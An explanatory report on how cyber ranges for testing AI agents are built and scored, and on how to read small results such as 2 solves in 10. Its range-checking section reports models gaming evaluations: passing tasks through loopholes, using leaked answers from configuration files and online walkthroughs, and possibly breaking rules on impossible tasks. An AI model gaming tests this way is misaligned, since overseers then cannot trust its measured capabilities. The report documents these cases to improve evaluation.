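# Designing Cyber Capability Evaluations and Interpreting a 2 in 10 Success Rate

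## What a cyber range test is and what it counts

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which people or AI systems can practise or test an attack or a defence. Government institutes, private laboratories and AI developers use ranges to find out how far an AI model can carry a cyber attack without human help. They put the model into the network, give it an objective, and let it work until it reaches it or uses up a fixed allowance. They then reset the network and repeat the test. The result is a count, such as 3 successes in 10 attempts. These counts now inform decisions about when companies release models and how governments prepare for them.

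### Models, agents and attempts

Here, a model is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that takes in text and produces text in reply. It handles text in tokens, which are chunks the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. On its own, a model can only produce text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that it can run a command, read the output, and use that output to choose its next command, over many steps and without a person directing it. The software that connects the model to its tools is called the scaffold. It also gives the model instructions and some memory of its earlier work.

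A test of an agent always tests the model and its scaffold together, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A success rate therefore describes the two together, and the same model may well score higher in a better scaffold.

An attempt, or run, is one try at a task from a fresh start. Evaluators make several because agents behave differently from one attempt to the next. A small early difference, such as which machine the agent looks at first, can make two attempts at the same network unfold very differently, and Anthropic notes that mistakes can compound over a long task.

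Each attempt also needs a stopping point. Evaluators usually set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may process in one attempt, though some cap the number of turns, the hours or the money instead. These caps keep tests affordable and comparable, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post on its work with the testing firm Irregular. They also limit what a failure shows, because an agent that runs out of tokens halfway through might have succeeded with a larger budget.

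### From puzzles to networks

Before ranges, evaluators relied mostly on capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs). A CTF is a self-contained security puzzle that the agent solves by finding a hidden string called the flag. Grading is easy because the agent either produces the string or does not. AISI keeps a suite of 96 narrow, self-contained tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lowest level as suited to someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the highest as requiring ten or more years in the field.

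These puzzles are now almost too easy to measure progress among the best models, because a test that one model always passes cannot show how much better the next one is. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the model had solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimates that each of these tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more.

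Each CTF also tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of actions across many machines, and a failure at any point can end it. If an agent has a 0.95 probability of completing each step and gets one chance at each, its probability of completing 32 steps is 0.95^32, or about 0.19. It would finish the whole chain about one time in five, despite looking nearly perfect on separate puzzles. Real agents can retry steps within an attempt, and real steps vary in difficulty, so this calculation shouldn't be used to predict a score. But it does show how a model can have near-perfect results on puzzles and a mediocre result on a network.

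A cyber range tests how well an AI agent can carry out a chain of attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ranges as expert-built networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities, arranged into a sequence of attacks that starts just after the attacker has gained access, so the agent does not have to break in from outside.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

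AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, which are intermediate objectives that run from first reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network. The builders estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI described The Last Ones as a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its December announcement that two OpenAI models had solved a harder range.

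An attempt that reaches the final objective is a full solve. No model had fully solved The Last Ones until April 2026, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. The average across all ten attempts was 22 steps, so some of the unsuccessful attempts also got past the early steps.

The same model failed on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment). AISI cautioned that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

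A month later, AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had provided. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during or after training. The newer checkpoint fully solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence that the model's ability doubled, because luck alone can produce a gap of that size between two batches of ten attempts. The case for a stronger checkpoint is better with Cooling Tower included, where the model went from no solves to three. A model's name is not enough to identify a result, since April's 3 in 10 and May's 6 in 10 are both results for "Claude Mythos Preview". AISI notes that its estimates can shift with later versions of the same model, even without a new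 release.

Full solves were no longer rare by the summer of 2026. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it solved The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released models had already solved it, and the best results were 6 and 7 solves in 10 attempts.

### Who runs the tests and who uses them

AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. It uses the results to inform how governments prepare, and it works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses.

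Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. CAISI tests models before public release under agreements with their developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the model can do rather than how often it refuses.

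Irregular, a private laboratory that tests models for developers and governments, divides its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra between puzzles and networks in roughly the same way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers well-scoped single challenges, long scenarios in which the agent has to carry out an attack from start to finish, and a third set of tests that uses real software and hardware.

Developers also run their own tests, and these have the most direct consequences. Several developers have committed to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they must put stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber ability is "Critical", and one way for a model to meet it is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concluded that GPT-6 Astra had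 reached that level. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It based its conclusion on several benchmarks and on assessments by human experts, which seems right for a decision of that size, since no single range count would have been enough.

Demand for such results is growing. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. It argued that policymakers and corporate security teams need better tests to predict what a model will be able to do and whether it is safe to deploy.

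### Why evaluators stop at about ten attempts

Ten attempts is very few, given what depends on the results. In its comparison of open and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, or 350 attempts in all. A range is a single task, so the ten attempts at it are the whole sample.

Money is part of the reason, though perhaps a smaller part than expected. By AISI's figures, an attempt that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten cost roughly $850, which a government institute can afford. The total rises when it has to test several models on several ranges, and when the ranges are harder. For example, the median successful attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

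Time is the tighter limit. That median attempt took 15.4 hours, and the median for the model's predecessor was 42.6 hours. Ten attempts of those lengths, run one after another, would take more than six days for the newer model and almost eighteen for the older one. Evaluators can run attempts in parallel, but only as many as the developer's systems allow. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports, based on testers' accounts, that testers often share one connection to the model and soon hit its usage limits.

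Evaluators may also have only days to work in. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects some access times from developers' published safety documents. An AI model helped compile them, and some were spot-checked. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 before its release, and three working days with Opus 4.6. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. An evaluator can run a hundred more attempts after the release, but their results come too late to inform the developer's decision to release the model.

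AISI wrote that it had run enough attempts in its experiments with larger token budgets to show that bigger budgets raise success rates, but too few to estimate the true rates precisely.

### A result of 2 in 10

Suppose an evaluator gives a new agent ten attempts at The Last Ones, and the agent fully solves it twice. This result falls between Kimi K3's 1 in 10 and the 3 in 10 from the first Mythos Preview test. A reader might attribute it to luck or conclude that the agent can now break into companies. To judge either interpretation, we need to know what the evaluator counted, how certain the rate is, and what the result implies for real networks.

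The count includes only full solves, so an attempt that ran out of tokens at step 31 and one that stalled at step 3 both count as failures. The choice of what to count can greatly change the impression a result gives. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of ten long scenarios, but its average success rate over the same scenarios was 59%. A result of 2 in 10 also applies only to a particular checkpoint, scaffold and token budget, so a reader needs to know all three before comparing it with another 2 in 10.

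The observed success rate is 20%. The true rate, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed over a very long series, is unknown. Another ten attempts under the same conditions could well produce one full solve, or three.

The last question is the hardest because more attempts do not help answer it. The Last Ones contains a route to the objective that its builders planted deliberately, and it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. From 3 solves in 10, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had network access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. UK AISI and CAISI later drew almost the same conclusion about Kimi K3 from a single solve. That is reasonable, since one genuine success is enough to show that an agent can do something. But neither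 1 in 10 nor 3 in 10 on this range can establish how often an agent would succeed against a company that is watching its network.

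## Building the simulated network

Before testing a model, the builders of a range choose a threat model: who the attacker is supposed to be, where in the network the attack starts, what kind of organisation owns the network and what counts as harm. These choices largely determine what a result can mean. In The Last Ones, the attacker starts inside a weakly defended company network, so a full solve doesn't show whether the model could break in from outside.

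### Choosing the threat

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend starting even earlier, with the decision that the test will inform. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and worries that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure. If the official cares only about developers who already work at those sites, the test should measure skill at moving from one machine to others inside the network, which matters far more than skill at researching a target from outside, since an employee already knows the site.

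The last stage in the example sets a threshold: the system counts as dangerous if its code can spread through the network and cause damage 10% of the time. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on this figure while they design the test, because a dispute after the results are in does far more harm. The interpretation of a 2 in 10 result depends on the threshold. An observed rate of 20% is above a threshold of 10% and well below one of 50%, though ten attempts leave some uncertainty in both cases.

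Evaluators can use records of real attacks to choose what to test. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) used more than 12,000 real instances of attempted AI use in cyber attacks, and incident data from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and the security firm Mandiant, to find the stages that hold attackers back. An AI model that removes one of these bottlenecks changes the threat more than one that speeds up an already easy stage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sorts scenarios by features such as attacker, target, type of attack and level of defence, and keeps only those in which AI would give the attacker appreciable extra help.

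According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), AI evaluation frameworks have begun to account for particular attackers, but not yet systematically. AISI's summary of its ranges specifies the target and the starting point but not the attacker. Irregular, by contrast, built one scenario around a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants sensitive data from a production database. Two solves in ten attempts at that scenario would not measure the same thing as two in ten at The Last Ones.

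### What capture-the-flag tasks left out

AISI began building ranges because CTFs did not look much like the systems it was worried about. Ghanem explained in the February 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that most CTFs ran only on Linux servers, whereas a company network also contains Windows machines. CTF networks were flat, meaning that every machine could reach every other one, and a quick scan showed the agent the whole layout. They had few convincing false leads, and very few modelled the monitoring that companies use to catch intruders. Success usually meant finding a string, which does not show whether the agent could have got the data out or affected anything in the outside world.

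The 40 professional-level tasks that Zhang, Perry and colleagues collected in *Cybench* (2024) fit most of this description. The agent works in a Linux environment, and any target servers sit on the same shared network. The format made grading easy, and past competitions supplied a human baseline. The fastest team had needed 2 minutes for the easiest task and almost 25 hours for the hardest. Without hints, the models of the time solved no task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

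Ghanem did not think these faults were inherent in CTFs, since evaluators could add monitoring and decoy machines. But people enter CTF competitions for fun, so designers leave out the dull parts of an intrusion, such as patiently exploring a network and backing out of dead ends. Ghanem suspected that these were among the real bottlenecks for attackers. If so, a CTF score overstates the ability of an agent that is clever only over short stretches. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) also objects to testing skills in isolation.

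*AEGIS* (2026) found that existing evaluations of AI attack tools still relied on single machines, flat networks, simulations or small parts of a system. Its tests used part of a network from a large defence exercise, with 4 Linux servers, 7 Windows servers, 30 Windows workstations and 5 network appliances, divided into four compartments.

### AISI's design

AISI chose to build the network from virtual machines on its own physical servers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Builders can put Windows on one and outdated software on another, and connect them however they like. AISI could have kept the containers it used for CTFs and added software to imitate firewalls. A container is a lightweight package that shares the core of its host's operating system, so a group of containers on a Linux server behaves like a group of Linux machines. AISI decided that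 with containers, other operating systems and realistic monitoring would remain too hard to include.

Designers can divide the network into segments separated by firewalls, so an agent that controls one machine sees only part of the network. The agent has to work out what is in the other segments, try to get through the firewalls, and perhaps try again later with information it found elsewhere.

Builders also have to spread information coherently across the network. Ghanem gave the example of a suspicious-looking PDF in one part of the network that reveals how another part works. They must also measure the agent's effects. In a range with industrial equipment, they can emulate the controller that runs a machine and check whether the agent changed what it does, which is closer to the feared harm than finding a hidden string.

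Virtual machines also keep the agent contained. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* offers containers for simpler tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones. In both cases the model runs outside the simulated network, and the testing software passes the model's commands into it.

Defensive tools were the part of the plan that lagged. Ghanem wanted realistic ones in the ranges so that evaluators could see whether an agent set off alarms. Fourteen months later, when AISI published its first Mythos Preview results, its ranges still had neither defensive tools nor active defenders. Ghanem said suitable ranges were scarce because the people with the skills to build them are busy defending real networks, which may explain some of the delay. Most existing ranges were for training people, and their designers had limited the choices in order to teach one thing at a time.

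### Hand-built and generated ranges

Experts have traditionally scripted each range by hand, including its layout, services and attack. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes this as slow and costly, and concludes that automation can speed it up without replacing experts in designing the scenario. AISI credits the security company SpecterOps with designing and building the ranges used in its research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* says the company's scenarios come from attacks its staff have carried out for clients. This is a sales page, so its comparisons with other products deserve little weight, but practitioners are plausibly the right people to judge whether a network feels real.

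Building ranges by hand yields few of them. AISI's spring 2026 results came from two, and a model might do well or badly on either because of a quirk of that range. A program can generate hundreds, usually by combining weaknesses from a stock. Ghanem objected that such combinations lose the coherent story, because nobody has thought about why a given document would be on a given machine. *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how well agents investigate an attack afterwards, takes an approach between the two. Its builders first write a blueprint that states what each scenario is meant to evaluate, then work through a 12-stage process in which human experts audit the key steps.

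*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automates nearly all of the work. It starts from isolated environments, each with one publicly known vulnerability in real software. AI agents attack each environment and record what the attack requires and what it gives the attacker, counting only abilities that a test has confirmed. These records show which attacks can be chained, since each attack must give the attacker what the next one requires. For example, an attack that only lets the attacker read files can't be followed by one that requires the ability to run commands. Of 257 environments, 239 passed this stage.

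The system then fits these pieces into templates of a three-tier company network, with one vulnerable machine in each tier. It examined 23,789 combinations and discarded 92% of them because the pieces did not match, which left 1,840 candidates. An agent with notes from the earlier attacks then tried to carry out the whole chain in each candidate network, while a separate verifier checked objectives hidden from the agent. The agent succeeded in 1,148 networks, which became a benchmark called RangeBench. Each of the benchmark's 287 distinct attack chains appears in four networks, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines, so Jiang and colleagues treat it as 287 independent problems rather than 1,148.

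In a sample of 200 candidates, 190 passed the checks on the environment itself, but the agent completed the attack in only 120 of them in the final stage. Without that stage, the builder would have accepted 70 ranges with no demonstrated solution, and models that failed on them might have looked weaker than they were.

Validation by an agent favours ranges that that agent can solve with help. Jiang and colleagues tested for this bias by giving 150 of the rejected candidates to a second model, which solved 12. They also audited 150 accepted ranges and found that in 146 the vulnerability still behaved as it had in its original environment.

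### Results by depth and information

Jiang and colleagues gave four models one attempt at each range under each of three conditions. Each attempt was limited to 300 turns and one hour. In the first condition, the agent received only an entry address and the objective. The second added a map of the network. The third also added a list of the services to target, the known vulnerability in each, and any credentials the agent needed. None of the conditions included instructions for carrying out the attacks.

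| Model | Reached first objective, full information | Completed chain, full information | Completed chain, address and map | Completed chain, address only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 20.1% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 14.9% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 6.6% | 4.5% |

Each objective can be reached only through the previous one, so the first two columns describe the same attempts at different depths. Kimi K3 reached the second objective in 64.2% of attempts, between its figures for the first and third. Among attempts that got through the first machine, between a quarter and almost half failed later. A puzzle score would not show these later failures. The failure rates do not show whether the agents lost track of a long task or met harder vulnerabilities further in. Jiang and colleagues say that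 distinguishing between these explanations would require attempts that start from a standard foothold.

Information made a much larger difference. The map alone helped little, and Kimi K3 completed about 2 chains in 10 with it. When it was also given the vulnerabilities and credentials, it completed more than 5 in 10 on the same networks. Interpreting a 2 in 10 result therefore requires knowing what information the model was given. Part of the gain from the fullest condition may come from memory, since naming a public vulnerability lets a model use what it learned about that vulnerability in training.

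Success was about ten percentage points lower in the largest networks than in the smallest, and agents made 51–74% more tool calls. The time limit may explain some of the drop in success. In the largest networks, the median attempt by each of the three stronger models took 57 to 64 minutes, so many attempts probably ran out of time. But GPT-5.6-Luna's success fell by a similar amount with a median of 35 minutes, which suggests that the extra machines also made the task harder apart from the time limit.

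With 287 independent chains, Jiang and colleagues calculate a worst-case margin of error of 8 percentage points on each success rate and 16 on the difference between two conditions or models. The gain from the map-only condition to full information exceeds 16 points for every model. The effect of network size does not, and neither does the gap between any model and the one ranked just below it, so the ranking is less certain than it appears in the table.

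RangeBench also shares some of the limitations Ghanem saw in CTFs. Its machines are Linux containers, with no Windows domains or cloud services, and each chain is a sequence of three attacks with no branching routes. It is well suited to comparing conditions because it has many problems and varies one thing at a time. The Last Ones, with 32 steps, is a better test of whether an agent can sustain a long attack.

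### Planted paths

The ranges from SpecterOps and from Jiang and colleagues all contain a planted path, as The Last Ones does. The main advantage is that someone can show the task is possible. If the agent fails, the evaluator can then attribute the failure to the agent, its scaffold or its budget rather than to a network with no way through. A known path also lets builders divide the attack into steps, estimate how long an expert would need, and give every model the same problem.

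Planting an attack path guarantees that the network can be broken into, a guarantee no real attacker has. A company's network may contain no route that a given agent could find, so a success rate on planted paths applies only to networks known to be breakable. The planted path is also not always the only one. Jiang and colleagues show that each of their ranges has a working route, but they don't claim that there are no others. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to map everything that would count as a pass, so that they can be confident no easier approach exists. This is feasible for a small puzzle, but probably can't be fully achieved for twenty machines running real software.

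AISI has also used a system without a planted attack path. Staff spent two weeks using several models to search a staging version of their own research platform, a copy where engineers try out changes before they go live. They found several real problems, including an unknown fault in the cloud set-up that let an attacker impersonate other users. Because nobody had planted the fault, finding it is better evidence about real systems than a solve on a range. But if the search had found nothing, AISI could not have told whether the models were weak or the platform was secure. Staff also directed the search, so it did not measure what an agent can do alone.

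Builders can plant a path and still recover some realism. *SecRespond* uses real software flaws or configuration errors, and delivers its attacks over the network so that they leave natural traces. A success rate such as 2 in 10 is hard to interpret without a planted path, because the failed attempts might have had no way to succeed.

### Checking the range

The simplest check is to run the known solution. Zhang and colleagues added a solution script to each Cybench task, and an automated system runs it to confirm that the task still works. They also added a probe that checks whether the target servers respond. AISI encourages the same practice in *Inspect Cyber*, its free software package for building such tests, and Inspect Evals' *Cybench* includes solution versions of its challenges for this purpose.

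A script proves that the route works, but testing whether someone could find it requires a person who has not seen the solution. Ghanem said that AISI had people attempt its custom CTFs, mainly to get a human baseline. Such attempts can also expose missing clues and accidental shortcuts.

An unsolvable range produces scores of zero, typically with every model stalling at the same place. A very hard step can produce the same pattern, so when Mythos Preview first failed on Cooling Tower, the score alone could not have ruled out a fault in the range. The newer checkpoint solved the range three times, which ruled out such a fault.

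Wrong instructions can also make a task seem unsolvable, even when the network works. In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one in 122 attempts by seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that an error in the instructions led agents in some of these attempts to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. Failures in those attempts are weak evidence about how capable the models are, and AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks also make models more likely to break rules. It is now adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

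Other faults raise scores. CAISI examined results from CVE-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular known vulnerability to produce some effect on a server. Several models had produced the effect without using the vulnerability. They did so on the same few tasks, which suggests loopholes in the tasks rather than a peculiarity of one model. On a range, the signs of a loophole would be a full solve that skipped intermediate steps or used surprisingly little of its budget. An unexpected route is a defect when it exists only because of how the builders set up the simulation, or when it is so easy that the range no longer tests the intended skill. Otherwise it can be acceptable, since a real attacker would also take a shortcut.

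Leaked solutions also raise scores, and they tend to show up as correct answers with no work leading to them. CAISI found that someone had accidentally left a Cybench answer in a configuration file that agents could read, and that two OpenAI models had found answers in online walkthroughs. Solutions can also leak through training data. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that wrote out a file's contents, including the flag, without opening the file. Builders can test for memorised answers by randomly changing details of the task, although Gekker and colleagues warn that capable models may still recognise a task after superficial changes.

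Most of the fixes are simple. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends deleting leftover files, closing unintended routes, stating the rules clearly and comparing records of attempts with the intended solution. Deciding how much internet access to allow is harder. In cyber tests, CAISI now limits agents' internet access to installing software and visiting approved sites, which keeps them away from walkthroughs but also from information a real attacker could look up.

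*Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the name Irregular invented for a fictional company in its malicious-employee scenario matched a real internet domain. The agents had internet access, and in a handful of attempts they mistook the real site for part of the exercise. Irregular had checked the name when it built the scenario but missed the match. It now calls for rechecking names before every run, because people register new domains all the time. Such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns in, so nobody could have detected the fault from a success rate.

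## Scoring a run: full solves, steps and human working time

An attempt at a range can last many hours, and evaluators need a score that lets them compare it with other attempts. The simplest score records whether the agent achieved a full solve. A step score counts the steps the agent completed. Evaluators also use human working time, rating each task by how long an expert would need and then estimating the length of task a model can handle. The same model can look weak on one of these scores and strong on another.

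### Full solves and steps

A full solve is the closest of these scores to the harm that a range's builders had in mind. Counting only full solves also avoids having to decide how much credit to give a partial attack, but it ignores how far the failed runs got. Claude Opus 4.6 had no full solves of The Last Ones in April 2026, and an agent that never got past the first machine would get the same score.

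The step score measures partial progress, which the full-solve rate leaves out. AISI found that Opus 4.6, the older model, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, second to Mythos Preview's 22. Full solves alone, at 0 in 10 for Opus 4.6 and 3 in 10 for Mythos Preview, could suggest a difference in kind.

Taken together, the two scores show that most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, an average of 22 steps against 16, comes from its three full solves. Its ten attempts completed about 220 steps in total. The full solves account for 96 of these, which leaves about 124 for the seven failures, or roughly 18 each. That is only a step or two more than Opus 4.6's average.

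The same subtraction works for Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI compared with an earlier model, GLM-5.2, in July.

| Model | Full solves in 10 | Average steps, all attempts | Average steps, failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | 3 | 22 | about 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 have almost the same step score, but only one of them counts as having solved the range, because of a single successful attempt. By July the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, which leaves little room to rank their successors by step score.

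But one step might take an expert five minutes and the next an afternoon, and the builders decide where each step begins and ends. If they split an early step into three, every agent that got past it would be credited with two more steps without being more capable. So an agent that completes 22 of 32 steps hasn't necessarily completed 69% of the attack, or of the 20 hours of work an expert would need.

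An older AISI range, divided into nine flags graded by difficulty, shows how uneven the stages can be. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for the first three flags. Models were increasingly able to capture the easiest, but success rates for the other two remained low. In its charts for The Last Ones, AISI marks some steps as milestones, so readers can see whether an agent reached a significant point in the attack or just completed a few more easy steps.

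A model can also earn partial credit without fully solving any task. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that measures how far models get in exploiting 41 known vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser. Its highest milestone is the ability to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but reached the highest milestone on none of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20. Someone who saw only the 32% might think that Kimi K3 could fully exploit about a third of the vulnerabilities.

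### Where the failures fall

The average number of steps completed doesn't show where each attempt stopped. If all eight failures in the 2 in 10 result on The Last Ones stopped after step 18, the average over the ten attempts is 20.8 steps. If they instead stopped after steps 4, 9, 13, 17, 20, 24, 27 and 30, the average and the 20% full-solve rate are the same, but the explanation for the failures is probably different.

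Eight failures at the same step suggest a specific obstacle. The agent may lack a particular skill or keep missing one piece of information, or the range may have a fault that two attempts happened to avoid. The full-solve rate could rise sharply if a new version of the model gets past the obstacle or a human attacker supplies the missing piece. It is hard to say how sharply, because only two attempts have reached the later steps.

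Eight failures scattered across different steps suggest that the agent can do each part of the work, but not reliably enough to do all of it in one attempt. The success rate would rise mainly if the agent became more reliable throughout. A hint about one step would help less than it would if all eight runs had failed there, and a fault in the range is also a less likely explanation.

GLM-5.2's results look more like those of a model stopped by an obstacle. It reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, and then stalled. AISI warns that such a trajectory can't show why a model stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for a particular step or been unable to sustain a long plan. Evaluators could learn more by starting some attempts beyond the obstacle, much as Jiang and colleagues propose for their generated ranges.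 If the model then made good progress, the skipped step was probably the problem.

Another approach is to report each stage separately. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) does this for 46 runs of a contest in which agents both attacked and defended machines. Its confidence intervals correspond to 13 runs that gained initial access, 6 that captured the first flag and 1 that captured the last. In defence, 25 runs fixed a vulnerability, but only 7 met the stricter standard of a complete defence. One attacking agent found ways to gain greater control of a machine but captured no flags, so its progress would not appear in a count of flags. The runs lasted only 15 minutes, so some agents might have got further with more time.

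For The Last Ones, AISI's charts show the average and the spread between the best and worst attempts. This is better than an average alone, but readers can't see whether attempts clustered in the middle. With only ten attempts, evaluators could print every stopping point in a single line.

### How small gains compound

If an agent has one try at each of 32 independent and equally hard steps, its full-solve rate is *p*^32, where *p* is its probability of completing a step. A full-solve rate of 20% requires a *p* of about 0.951, and small increases in *p* from there raise the rate substantially.

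| Reliability per step | Full-solve rate over 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 95.1% | 20% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

If an agent's score on a test of single steps rose from 95.1% to 98%, its rate of full solves would more than double.

Under the same assumptions, the average number of steps an agent completes before its first failure is *p* + *p*^2 + … + *p*^32, since each term is the probability of completing at least that many steps. An agent that averaged 16 steps would have a *p* of about 0.953 and finish the range in about 22% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but finished none of its ten attempts. An agent with a true rate of 22% would fail all ten about 9% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence against the assumptions. Later steps being harder than early ones, or attempts running out of tokens before the end, could explain it.

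Real steps break all of these assumptions. An agent with a 50% chance on each of five independent tries gets past a step about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5), so it can complete a step reliably even if its individual actions often fail. Retries help much less when the agent lacks the necessary knowledge, because every try then fails for the same reason. A step may also have more than one route through it, and two independent routes that each work 80% of the time give a 96% chance of getting through. Steps also affect one another, because information found early can make a later step easier and tokens wasted early leave fewer for the rest.

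A result of 2 in 10 is no evidence that an agent is 95.1% reliable at each step, because a single hard step can produce the same result. An agent that always completes 31 of the steps and completes the remaining one 20% of the time also has a full-solve rate of 20%. Only improvement on the hard step can raise that rate. If the agent's success on that step rises to 60%, its expected result rises from 2 in 10 to 6 in 10.

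A full-solve rate can jump after a modest gain in ability, whether the gain is spread over many steps or concentrated on one. The change was abrupt on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved it in the 11 attempts it could complete before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. These counts can't establish whether the underlying gain was small or large, or which Astra model is better, because both Astra models solved the range in every attempt they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol's partial progress is harder to measure than it would be on The Last Ones, because AISI planted no route in Zero Energy whose steps evaluators could count.

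### Human working time

Full solves and steps are specific to one range, so 22 steps of The Last Ones is not directly comparable with a score on Cooling Tower or a set of puzzles. Human working time provides a common scale. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon, which uses this scale, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take human experts. METR originally used a rate of 50%.

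METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. In a common form of the curve, the probability of completing a task that takes an expert time *t* is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

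Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the probability of success is one half, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the probability is 0.8. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and if *b* is 1, it is a quarter as long.

A time horizon measures task length in human working time, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, and success on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A cyber range is a single task, so a horizon is a poor guide to how an agent will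 perform on it. A model that averages 50% success on 20-hour tasks might solve The Last Ones every time or never.

AISI applies the method to its suite of narrow tasks. It said in its May post that it did not estimate horizons from its ranges because it had only two. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the narrow tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then tested models with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and found the task length at which each would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI says the figure holds only for its set-up, that token budget, and tasks similar to those in the suite.

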